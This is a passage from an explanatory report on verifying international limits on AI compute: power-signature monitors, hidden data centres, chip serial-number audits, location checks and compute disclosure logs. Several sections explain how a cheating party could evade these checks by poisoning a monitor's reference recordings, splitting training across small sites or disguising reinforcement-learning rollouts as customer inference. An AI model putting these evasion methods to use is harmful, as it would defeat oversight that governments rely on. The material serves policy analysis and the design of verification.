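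Rahman and Tajdari argue that the verifier has a physical advantage in the long run, because training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, and a prover can spread out the extra energy use but not avoid it. This argument is most useful if the verifier knows how many tokens the chip processed. If the verifier doesn't know, the prover can exploit all the uncertainty about energy per operation that Kimpson and colleagues measured.

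### Flagging anything that was not declared

A verifier need not anticipate every disguise if it learns what permitted work looks like and flags everything else. Scher and Thiergart had proposed recording the signatures of permitted workloads on the prover's chips, and Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the idea on an H200. The sensor was a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and picks up changes in the current. It recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle or ran training, inference and other jobs. The check worked as follows:

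1. Kimpson recorded the permitted work, which consisted of reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle.
2. Software cut the recordings into five-second windows and summarised the pattern of current in each window with 25 numbers.
3. A statistical model learned from these windows and gave each new window a score, which was higher the less it resembled permitted work.
4. Separate recordings of permitted work set the threshold, so that 5 percent of their windows scored above it.
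5. During monitoring, a new window began every second, and an alarm started when three out of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

Although the model never learned from an example of training, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of windows with prohibited training, including training disguised in five different ways. On a separate test day, Kimpson embedded bursts of training, lasting between five seconds and four minutes, in declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 bursts that the recordings captured in full, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. In 47 cases, an alarm was already active when the burst began. A conventional classifier that had learned from examples of training also detected every burst, but it raised three alarms on declared inference, while the monitor raised none.

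The new method raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, and the chip was idle at the time. Fewer than 30 minutes of that work were inference, so the false-alarm rate on a busy chip is uncertain. Kimpson's upper bound, at 95 percent confidence, is 6.3 alarms per hour.

An alarm means the chip did something undeclared, which may not be training. The monitor sounded an alarm almost constantly while the chip ran undeclared non-AI work, such as large matrix multiplications. It also flagged a training program that discarded every update and so never changed the model. The prover would therefore have to declare harmless jobs too. Baker and colleagues suggest moving non-AI work to other kinds of processor where possible.

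### How a bad reference hides training

The monitor's reference consists of recordings of permitted work, which the verifier makes on chips the prover controls. A verifier would immediately notice some mistakes in the reference. For example, when Kimpson left out all idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle.

Other mistakes go unnoticed because they raise the threshold. Kimpson tested a reference whose model was trained only on answer generation, but whose threshold was set from recordings that also included idle time. The model gave idle windows high scores because it had not been trained on them, and this pushed the threshold above the scores of both idle time and hidden training. The monitor then missed all 188 bursts of hidden training, but it appeared to be working perfectly because it raised no alarms on declared work.

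A dishonest prover could produce the same effect by training during the reference recording. The threshold lets through 95 percent of the windows used to set it, so if training makes up more than 5 percent of those windows, the threshold rises to the level of training. Kimpson added 18 training windows, or 90 seconds, to 340 windows of permitted work. The monitor then missed every window of one hidden run, in which training and inference shared the chip. Training can also corrupt the recordings from which the monitor's model learns. When training made up 7 percent of those recordings, the monitor accepted ordinary training of a whole model as permitted work.

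To expose a silent failure, the verifier can run a known training job and check whether the monitor flags it. The monitor that had missed all 188 bursts flagged only 0.17 percent of such a job, while a working one flagged all of it. This test would not have exposed the 90 seconds of added training, because ordinary training still scored above the raised threshold and only the better-hidden run scored below it. The test job therefore has to resemble the permitted work as closely as a real disguise would, which again requires the verifier to anticipate disguises.

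The verifier also has to ensure that no training takes place while it records the reference. Witnessing the recording is not enough, because a witness cannot see what a chip is computing. Kimpson does not describe how to solve this problem. The verifier could record the reference on its own chips, as Baker and colleagues propose, but those chips would have to produce the same signatures as the chips being verified.

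### From one chip to 100,000

One alarm in 8.8 hours is tolerable for a single chip. If 100,000 chips each independently raised alarms at that rate, there would be about 11,000 alarms an hour. Investigating them all, at ten minutes each, would require about 1,900 people on duty at all times. At the upper limit for inference, 6.3 alarms per chip-hour, there would be 630,000 an hour.

Much longer tests could show whether the true rate is lower. A verifier would need about three chip-years of declared work without an alarm to establish, with 95 percent confidence, that a chip raises less than one false alarm a year. A cluster of 1,000 chips could provide this in just over a day. A fleet of 100,000 chips, each raising less than one false alarm a year, would still produce up to 11 an hour, but a team of inspectors could handle them.

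The verifier can also count how many chips are in alarm at once. In Kimpson's test, the idle chip spent at most about 0.1 percent of its time in alarm. If busy chips had the same false-alarm rate, about 100 out of 100,000 would be in alarm at any moment, and a forbidden run that occupied 4,000 chips would stand out. Spreading the run over more chips for part of the day would not hide it much better, because the average number in alarm would stay about the same.

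This reasoning assumes that false alarms are independent, and in a real data centre they often would not be. A software update or a new model could change the signatures of thousands of chips at once, which would look just like the start of a large undeclared run. Signatures also vary from day to day. Using a short reference recorded in a single session, Kimpson flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days, compared with 11 percent in the rest of that session. The verifier would need new recordings whenever the prover changed its models, and each recording would give the prover another chance to corrupt the reference.

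All the AI work in the experiment used one small model with 168 million weights, on one chip. A commercial data centre serves many models, and nobody has tested how the method performs as the list of permitted work grows. A longer list probably makes it easier for hidden training to resemble permitted work. The margin was already small in the experiment, where the best-hidden run scored at least 0.658 against a threshold of 0.629.

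Classifiers that learn from examples of training also make errors on new models. Kimpson applied two classifiers, built from Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings, to the new data. One detected all three runs in which training and inference shared the chip, but it also flagged every window in which the chip was processing prompts. The other rarely flagged prompt processing but missed one of the three runs entirely. Both sets of recordings came from the same type of chip, although the measuring equipment differed in sampling rate and filtering.

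### Where to put the meter

Baker and colleagues note that a few standard electricity meters could measure a whole data centre, while precise readings from each chip might require an extra component between every chip and its power supply. Kimpson's clamp was easier to fit, but it missed the current that the chip drew through its slot in the server. A meter further away captures all the power, but that includes the power used by processors, fans and cooling equipment, which the verifier then has to subtract.

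Wherever the meters are, inspectors have to check for hidden power cables and generators. They can compare the readings with the heat the building gives off. The electricity company's records cannot replace on-site meters because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, a load of 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s draw, does not by itself identify an AI data centre.

A single power meter may be enough to detect a large training run. Thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls in the same rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed software that tracks this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In simulated power data, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs within five minutes. The meter has to take at least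 two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

With one meter per building, false alarms are much easier to manage. The software wrongly flagged 1 percent of five-minute periods, which would mean about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from successive periods and raised an alarm only when the total was strong enough. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this method produced three false alarms.

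They also simulated eight ways for an operator to disguise the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step hid it well. The best version concealed training in 73 percent of five-minute periods, but the combined test still detected 87 percent of these runs within a day. In experiments with a small language model, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 percent. Nobody knows whether the increase would be as large for a frontier model.

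Several innocent activities, such as processing requests in large batches or running certain scientific programs, produce a power rhythm similar to that of training. A chip's own power control can also produce a regular fluctuation. A permitted small training run would also trigger the alarm, and the rhythm does not show how large the run is. To determine its size, the verifier would again have to estimate operations from energy.

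A forbidden run may also be too small a part of the building's load to detect. In the simulations, the software detected training that made up 20 percent of the load, the smallest share tested. A run on 4,000 out of 100,000 chips would make up about 4 percent. Metering separate sections of the building would make such a run easier to detect, but would require more equipment and produce more false alarms. The study did not include training without synchronised steps, which has no common rhythm to detect.

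Batteries or other energy storage between the chips and the meter could completely smooth out the rhythm of training. Grid operators already want data centres to smooth their demand, so a prover would have an innocent reason to install such equipment. The verifier could place a meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. But if the storage is inside the racks, the meter has to be there too.

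None of these signatures would expose a declared model working on a forbidden question, because the chips do the same kind of calculation whatever the question is. Compute accounting could easily miss such a job too. If 100 of a fleet's 100,000 chips spent a week on the question, they would use 0.1 percent of that week's chip-hours. The lowest ceiling that Kimpson and colleagues calculated for hidden work is 5.9 percent of capacity, almost 60 times as high.

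## Whether chips can be hidden from the verifier

Network taps and power meters work only in buildings that the verifier knows about. If the prover trains a forbidden model in a secret data centre, the equipment in the declared ones records nothing unusual. Cankaya's monitoring system does not include the search for secret sites, although everything else in it depends on that search. Better monitoring of declared data centres also gives a cheat more reason to build an undeclared one.

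The search is partly a political problem, since governments would have to open undeclared buildings to inspectors and share records of chip sales. How much access the inspectors need depends on how small a hidden cluster can be and still matter, which is a technical question.

### How big a hidden cluster has to be

An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. To complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three months (7.8 million seconds), a prover needs

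10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,500 chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about 10 megawatts (MW) for 10,000 H100s gives a load of 33 MW, roughly that of 25,000 American homes. If a rack holds 32 chips and takes up three square metres, including its share of the aisles, the racks need about 3,000 square metres, less than half a football pitch. A prover with more patience, or more buildings, can make each site much smaller:

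| Plan for 10²⁶ FLOP | Chips per site | Power per site | Floor space for racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months, one site | 32,500 | 33 MW | 3,000 m² |
| One year, one site | 8,000 | 8 MW | 750 m² |
| Three months, 100 sites | 325 | 0.33 MW | 30 m² |
| One year, 100 sites | 80 | 0.08 MW | 8 m² |

Cooling and electrical equipment would add to the floor space and power needed. Newer chips would reduce both, because they do more calculations per watt and per rack. At about 1 kW per chip, the 200,000 chips in xAI's Colossus 1 draw about 200 MW. A verifier that could find every site of that size might still miss a forbidden training run at a site one-sixth as large.

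### Satellites, heat and electricity

A large data centre is hard to hide from satellites while it is under construction. Analysts can see the cleared land, the new substation, the rows of cooling units and the backup generators without the prover's permission. Satellite imagery is much less effective if the prover puts the chips in an existing factory or underground. A hall of 3,000 square metres is an ordinary size for an industrial building, and its roof looks the same from above whether it covers AI chips or machine tools.

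Heat is harder to conceal, because nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. The thermal cameras on the American Landsat satellites, whose images are public, have a resolution of about 100 metres. Spread over a 100-metre square, 33 MW is 3,300 watts per square metre, more than three times the strength of the midday sun. But most of this heat escapes in warm air or water, which a thermal camera registers poorly. A site with 325 chips adds only 33 watts per square metre over the same area, which is hard to distinguish from the normal differences between roofs. Many factories also give off tens of megawatts, so even a clear thermal image shows only that something in the building uses a lot of energy.

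National electricity statistics are too coarse to reveal a hidden cluster. China uses roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, and a 33 MW cluster running all year would use 0.003 percent of that. Records for individual customers would be more useful, but the prover's government may control the company that keeps them, and a site with its own generators may not appear in them.

These methods therefore produce a list of suspicious buildings. Suppose a country has 20,000 sites that draw at least 8 MW, and analysts can use images and records to rule out 99 percent of those without hidden chips. Inspectors would still have about 200 sites to visit. That is feasible if the agreement allows visits at short notice, before anyone can empty the racks. For sites below 1 MW, the list would be far too long, and the verifier would need a tip from an informant or an intelligence service.

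### Counting chips from factory to scrap

A verifier can also start from the chips. If it knows how many the prover has acquired and how many have been destroyed, the rest should be in declared data centres:

undeclared chips = chips acquired − chips declared − chips destroyed.

Small errors in these totals can hide a large cluster. In a research note, Cankaya expected the equivalent of 100 million H100s worldwide by 2027, and a cluster of 32,500 chips would be about 0.03 percent of that. Estimates based on company accounts or customs statistics are unlikely to be that precise.

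A list of serial numbers works much better than a total. Suppose the verifier knows the serial numbers of a million chips sold to the prover, and 32,500 of those chips have gone to a secret site. Inspectors pick chips from the list at random and ask to see them. With 91 checks, they have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of the diverted chips, even though they don't know where the secret site is. If the list contains ten million chips and 32,500 are still diverted, they need about 920 checks.

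The inspection must leave the prover no time to fetch a missing chip from its hiding place, and inspectors must confirm that what they see is a working chip. *AI Chip Smuggling*, an analysis by the British security institute BISI, warns that owners can pass an audit with non-functional replica servers while the real chips run elsewhere. Inspectors could switch the machine on and have the chip sign a fresh random number, but this check relies on a secret key inside the chip.

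If one chip in a hundred has been lost or thrown away without a record, 91 checks will turn up about one of those too, so a single missing chip is only weak evidence that the prover is hiding chips. The prover could also claim that hidden chips have broken. If 3 percent of a million chips fail each year, it could report 30,000 hidden chips as broken annually, almost enough for the three-month run. The verifier therefore has to see broken chips before they are destroyed.

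Someone also has to monitor the factories where chips are made. If each silicon wafer yields 30 working chips of the H100's size, the hidden cluster requires about 1,100 wafers. A plant that processes 30,000 wafers a month can make that many in little more than a day. Satellites can find the plant, but only inspectors or instruments inside it could detect one day of unrecorded production.

Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that a chip can pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller between the factory and the data centre. Each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. CNAS (2025) proposed that American companies notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership. These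 records would give investigators a starting point by showing who last reported having a chip, but they would not reveal a sale that both parties conceal.

American officials have hidden tracking devices in some suspicious shipments, according to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. This off-chip method doesn't rely on the buyer's honesty, but it applies only to shipments already under investigation.

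### The chips already missing

Smuggling to China gives some idea of how many chips can disappear from a supplier's records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collected evidence from indictments and investigative journalism and found nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted or missing by the end of 2025. Allowing for undetected cases, its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's computing power, with a 90 percent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

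Even the lowest figure is enough for nearly nine clusters of 32,500 chips. The gap between the lowest and highest figures is enough for another 40, so the uncertainty is much larger than the violation a verifier wants to detect.

Other estimates vary just as widely. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. Feldgoise explains that the more than ten known schemes set only a minimum. If half of all smuggling is undetected, Epoch AI's 300,000 known chips imply a total of 600,000. If 90 percent is undetected, the total is 3 million.

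Nobody seriously disputes that chips are smuggled. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

These figures measure how many chips are missing from American records, which is different from how many China would hide under an agreement. Many smuggled chips may sit in ordinary commercial data centres, and China could declare them. An agreement could encourage this by promising not to punish the owners. But the verifier would have no sales records to check the declaration against, so a government could declare 400,000 smuggled chips, keep another 100,000 secret and appear to be cooperating fully.

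### How a timed reply limits a chip's location

Location verification would let a supplier notice much sooner that a chip is not where it should be. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number, checks the signature on the reply, and uses the elapsed time to calculate how far away the chip could be.

Light travels at about 300,000 kilometres per second in empty space and about 204,000 in glass fibre. The signal goes out and back, so the distance d after an elapsed time t is at most

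d ≤ v × t / 2.

With v = 204,000 km/s, the speed of light in fibre, a reply that arrives after four milliseconds comes from a chip within about 400 kilometres. A careful verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, which raises the limit to 600 kilometres, because a hostile prover could build a radio link that is faster than fibre. The true distance is usually much shorter, because real cables take detours and the chip needs time to sign.

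All these delays make the chip seem further away than it is. An owner can slow the reply down but cannot make it arrive before light could make the trip, unless another machine has the key. The test can therefore prove that a chip is close to a landmark, but not that it is far away.

Whether this is enough to exclude a country depends on how far the server is from it. Singapore is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Hainan, China's southern island province, so a reply that reaches a server in Singapore within 12 milliseconds rules out Hainan and the mainland, even if the signal travels at the speed of light. Hanoi is about 130 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would need the reply within 0.9 milliseconds to rule out China.

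CSET's report *Tracking AI Chips* puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A circle with that radius covers 3,200 square kilometres, twice the area of Greater London, so the method cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. A prover could move chips from a declared building to a secret one a few streets away without changing the result. The reply also does not show who owns the chip, who is renting it or what it is computing.

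CSET compared timed replies with physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, satellite positioning, and estimates based on a chip's network connections. It judged only physical inspections and timed replies to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In its simulations of more than 10 million scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies. CSET recommends using timed replies with a small number of inspections.

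That ranking applies to catching smugglers. Against a government that can extract keys from chips, timed replies are less useful and inspections are more useful, whatever the inspections cost per chip. A missing reply may be the most valuable evidence of a hidden cluster. If the verifier has a list of serial numbers, it can ask what happened to every chip that has stopped replying. Chips also stop replying when they break or sit in a warehouse, so inspectors would have to see a sample of them.

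### From proposal to practice

Supporters expect the system to be cheap. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, that it would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each. The total would be at most about $12.5 million a year, less than the price of 420 H100s. Petrie, who designed the embedded off-switches described earlier, found in Nvidia's documentation that its processors already contain the necessary key. He told AI Frontiers, in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that the firmware update would not be much work, based on his experience as a firmware engineer at Intel.

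Hoefer (2025) argued in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that tracking chips' locations was not yet viable and risked doing more harm than good. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored them, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could track its chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

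On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced an expansion of its export-control programme. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), it will require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to run its free Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the software combines server data with communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be. Customers can use the results to prove the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits.

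Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but it has not said when the requirement takes effect or which GPU models it includes. According to Voltgrid News, the tool relies on signed reports that are available only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which excludes the H100. The requirement applies only to companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia. It may discourage a neocloud from reselling its chips, but a secret data centre that bought smuggled chips has no reason to install the software.

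The Chip Security Act would make chip tracking, which is now voluntary, a legal duty. Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, and in July 2026 they moved to fold it and two other chip bills into the annual defence bill. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The last senator whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The text released on 8 December contains new duties for businesses to track their chips. It is not yet law, but the House could vote within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

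The bill's practical effect will depend on which methods the Commerce Department accepts. As drafted, the bill allowed facility inspections, company statements or timed replies, and Faisal describes a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring. CSET considers inventory tools too insecure. If companies may choose the cheapest permitted method, they could comply with the law without producing evidence that would convince a rival government.

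An international agreement would need more than the act, which covers advanced chips shipped abroad from the United States. The act would not help China check how many chips American companies have at home, or help the United States count the chips Huawei makes for the Chinese market. Both governments would need the same access to each other's factories, sales records and data centres.

### What a lock would add

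A location check can alert the verifier that a chip has disappeared, but the chip keeps working. If the verifier takes eight months to find a hidden cluster of 32,500 H100s, the cluster has time to finish two training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Chips that need a regularly renewed licence to keep working, such as the compliance-locked chips that Baker and colleagues describe, would become useless soon after they disappeared.

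The proposals now before Congress do not go this far. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, stresses that timed replies create no "kill switches". IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes remote locking as a possible later step, once chips contain suitable mechanisms. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check of that licence before the chip could connect.

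Chips made before an agreement are the hardest to control, with or without on-chip locks. Some owners could install a firmware update that lets these chips respond to location checks, but the owner of a secret cluster would not. The verifier may not have a reliable list of the chips' serial numbers, and factory inspectors arrive too late to count them, so it has to rely on old sales records, the prover's own declaration, searches and informants.

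Once every new chip has a working lock, the hidden stock cannot grow, and it becomes less useful as its chips break down and fall behind newer ones. Petrie and Aarne expected older chips to stop being useful for frontier development after 2.7 to 3.9 years. But better algorithms let a prover reach the same capability with fewer or older chips, so a stock of several hundred thousand H100s could remain dangerous for longer than that estimate suggests.

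### Many small sites

A prover can also divide one training run among many buildings. With 100 sites, each needs only 325 chips and 0.33 MW for the three-month run, about as much power as a large office building uses. Satellites, thermal cameras and electricity records are close to useless for finding sites that small.

The main technical obstacle is communication, which DiLoCo, the method that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested, greatly reduces. Suppose a model has 500 GB of weights, each step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange results every 500 steps. Each site then has 5,000 seconds, about 83 minutes, to send 500 GB, which takes a connection of

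500 GB / 5,000 s = 100 MB per second = 0.8 Gb/s.

A company can rent such a connection, and encryption would make the traffic hard to distinguish from data backups. An intelligence agency might still notice that a hundred unrelated buildings exchange large amounts of data on the same schedule.

Memory sets a rough lower limit on the size of a site. During training, chips store several extra numbers for each weight. If these bring the total to eight times the size of the weights, one copy of the model fills 4 TB, the memory of 50 H100s with 80 GB each. The prover could make sites smaller by splitting one copy between buildings, but the buildings would then have to communicate much more often.

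When small sites train copies of a model separately for hundreds of steps, the copies drift apart, so the combined model may improve more slowly. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype had only two servers, so it cannot show how much slower the improvement would be with 100 sites and a frontier model. If the slowdown doubled the computation needed, the prover would need 65,000 chips for a three-month run. The prover would also have to find technicians and a cover story for every site, and the discovery of any one site could lead inspectors to the rest.

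Dividing the run among many sites hides the buildings but not the purchase of the chips. The 91 checks in the earlier example are as likely to pick a diverted chip when the 32,500 are in a hundred places as when they are in one. A good list of serial numbers is therefore more useful against this kind of cheating than better satellites. The list has to include small buyers, because a hundred front companies that each order 325 chips attract less attention than one that orders 32,500. It also misses consumer graphics cards, which are less suited to training large models, but people already own too many of them for any inspectorate to track.

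## Claims that outside measurement leaves unverified

If inspectors have found every chip, the taps and meters work, and every sampled calculation matches, the verifier knows roughly how much computing took place, where, and with which models and data. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute, its split between training and inference, its location and the origin of training data among the things that can be verified now or soon. Its view of the split is optimistic when the party being verified is a state, because a power meter can miss a lot of hidden work.

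An agreement may also depend on claims that this evidence cannot settle. An on-chip mechanism would help settle some of them but not others.

### What an experiment is for

Outside measurement cannot establish why a team trained a model. For example, training a model to find mistakes in its own reasoning might help researchers catch a deceptive model, and it would probably also make the trained model better at mathematics. The network traffic and power draw are the same whichever result the team wanted. A certificate from the chip would identify the code and data more reliably than a network tap, but it would not establish the team's purpose either, because the code and data don't contain it.

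A rule can classify an experiment by its effects instead of the motives behind it. Dean and Larsen would count an experiment as capabilities research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. They admit they cannot define the boundary precisely, but argue that its exact position matters little as long as a company cannot make large capability gains through permitted work. Somebody still has to predict what an experiment will lead to, and researchers often get this wrong.

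Another answer is to let rivals read the research. *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends a US-China deal that would make all AI research public. Foreign experts could then judge an experiment from its plans and results. The deal would give up the commercial secrecy that most off-chip designs try hard to protect, and a government that wanted to hide its aims could still write misleading plans.

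The same problem affects the use of finished models. A detailed question about a virus may come from a vaccine developer or from someone building a weapon. On-chip software could screen every question instead of a sample, which would help catch rare forbidden requests, but it would have the same text as an auditor and be no better at telling the two apart. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on inference. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, but none was rated adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

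### What happened before monitoring began

A tap records nothing from before its installation. If an engineer copied a model's weights onto a portable drive the week before, the originals are unchanged and nothing on the servers shows that a copy exists. Even an honest prover cannot prove that there is no copy.

The verifier can look for signs that someone is using the copy, but running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Weights of 500 GB fit in the memory of seven H100s, so one eight-chip server could run the model. A search that can find a hidden cluster of 32,500 chips would be no use for finding a single server.

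On-chip records also begin only when the approved firmware starts running. New chips could, however, refuse to run any weights that lack an approved signature. A copy without one would not run on those chips, but it would still run on an old H100.

In *Plan A*, a list of research questions that accompanied *AI 2040*, Larsen (2026) asks whether governments will be able to tell early on that they can prevent the theft of model weights. In the scenario, the countries resume building more capable models in January 2030, once they are confident in their protections. Larsen writes that the date could slip, but that the plan depends on the countries eventually agreeing whether theft is possible.

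Larsen also wants better ways to limit the gains from distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Distillation doesn't require any weights to leave the building, and the answers look like those sent to an ordinary customer.

### Work too small to register

On-chip mechanisms are most clearly better for small jobs. If 100 chips out of 100,000 spent a week on a forbidden job, a power meter would not detect it, but if each chip counted its certificates, the verifier would notice that one was missing.

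This advantage applies only to work done on secure chips. Ansari points out that developers are compressing capable models to run on consumer hardware, which no current proposal would monitor. An agreement on large data centres has to either accept that some work will happen on consumer hardware or limit the models before anyone releases them.

### Whether the rule limits the danger

Even if a verifier proves that a model used fewer operations than the limit, the model might still be dangerous. Baker and colleagues treat choosing effective rules as a separate problem that verification does not solve.

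A recent proposal shows how difficult the choice is. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so a lower number usually means a more capable model. Under a simple version of the rule, nobody would train a model below a certain perplexity until researchers could monitor AI behaviour better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such limits would be useful but worse than other proposals, partly because developers could game them. They give the example of a model that never uses the letter "Z", which could be extremely capable but would predict ordinary text badly wherever that letter occurs.

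Pachocki had already pointed out that the measure does not account for advances outside pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Limits on training compute have a similar gap. Ansari observes that current rules apply to training, while developers increasingly make models more capable afterwards by giving them more computing time per question or connecting them to tools. A model trained within the limit can therefore become more dangerous without further training.

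A rule may also create a new risk. In *AI 2040*, countries keep building data centres but restrict the research run on them. Larsen cites Tom Davidson's criticism that this compute is "dry tinder", because a government could quickly redirect it to capabilities research if the agreement collapsed. Larsen suggests limiting compute more and algorithms less, and expects that version to be easier to enforce.

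On-chip mechanisms would measure compliance with a bad rule more precisely without improving the rule itself. They could make the rule easier to replace, though, because a firmware update can change what the chip counts or blocks. Off-chip records offer a similar benefit, because a verifier can apply a new test to traffic the prover has already stored.

### Inference first, or training too

Since training is hard to verify, one option is to forbid it for a while and allow only inference from approved models. The verifier then has the simpler task of checking that a chip's work came from an approved model and looking for anything else the chip did. It doesn't have to add up operations or judge a training run. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists the claim that compute is "only being used for inference and not training" first among its examples.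 Lui reports that *AI 2040*'s verification plan would start with inference and add verified training later.

The main political argument is that a pause costs less if companies can keep serving customers. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* examines whether cryptography alone could prove that a chip does little besides an allowed computation, because this might make a pause possible with less political will. It also questions whether the problem is worth solving. If the American and Chinese governments only want some chips that run a fixed model, they could put them in a data centre in Greenland, where one technician from each country would jointly set up each chip.

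The Greenland plan relies on two people watching each other instead of on difficult cryptography. It would suit a modest number of new chips but is much less attractive for the millions already installed elsewhere. Companies and armed forces would also have to send their users' data to a site they do not control.

Lui warns against putting all or most technical and political effort into inference-only verification, but she does not oppose work on it or argue for concentrating on training instead. An agreement that can verify only inference has to forbid all training, including small safety experiments and updates that fix a dangerous fault. When the parties want to resume training, they will need working methods to verify it, and the proofs of training described earlier are years behind the proofs of inference. If researchers start on those methods only after the pause begins, governments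 may have to choose between extending the pause and resuming training without adequate checks.

Starting deployment with inference still seems right, because the tools for it are closer to ready. But governments need not divide research money by the same priorities, and the harder problem needs a longer lead time.

### How reinforcement learning blurs the line

Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to generating rollouts, the model's attempts at its tasks. Generating rollouts is inference, so a verifier that allows inference may unknowingly allow most of a training run.

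Suppose rollouts take 90 percent of a training run's compute and weight updates take the other 10 percent. The prover could generate the rollouts with an approved model in a declared data centre and record them as answers to a customer. The hidden cluster would then do only the updates, so it would need 3,000 chips instead of 30,000. A million rollouts of 10,000 tokens each, at four bytes per token, come to 40 GB, which is small enough to carry on a memory stick.

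The prover faces a serious obstacle because the hidden model changes with every update while the approved model that generates the attempts stays the same. Over time, the hidden model learns less from those attempts. To keep the two models matched, the prover would have to load the hidden model's new weights onto the declared machines, where a storage tap or a recomputed sample could reveal them.

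*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes measures that exploit this obstacle. Wiping the machines' memory every few minutes would erase a new checkpoint before the prover had finished uploading it. Recomputing outputs could reduce the capacity for hidden messages below 0.01 percent, which would stop the prover from smuggling out secret rollouts. Either measure alone would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms. The author guesses that developers would then need at least a year to find a workaround, if one exists, unless AI greatly speeds up their research.

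A year would be valuable, but the measures are not ready. Amodo Design estimates that a wipe would take 43 minutes even without disks, which is far too slow. Recomputation also catches only outputs that the approved model did not produce. If the prover openly records its rollouts as customer service, every answer will match. The verifier then needs company records to find out who received the answers and whether anyone trained on them.

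### What companies would disclose

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed a system for such records called verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD). In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every plan to slow AI development, short of switching the chips off, depends on something like it. Without such a system, a company that has promised to delay a training run or monitor its AI agents could break that promise on compute that nobody was watching.

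Dean and Larsen worked out the details a week later. Each company would log every job with its chip-hours, type of chip and time window, and add information that depends on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Who ran it | What it used | Link to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | Code and datasets | The agent that started it, and any jobs or agents it started |
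| Serving customers | Customer's key or login | Model, tokens and usually a transcript | Whether the outputs feed into training |
| Internal inference | Internal key | Model, tokens and usually a transcript | Whether the outputs feed into training, and any research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Model, tokens and usually a transcript | The jobs it monitors |

The log contains no transcripts for customers with zero-data-retention agreements, under which the company does not store prompts or answers. Rollouts count as internal inference, and the company would have to class them as capabilities work if they help train a more capable model.

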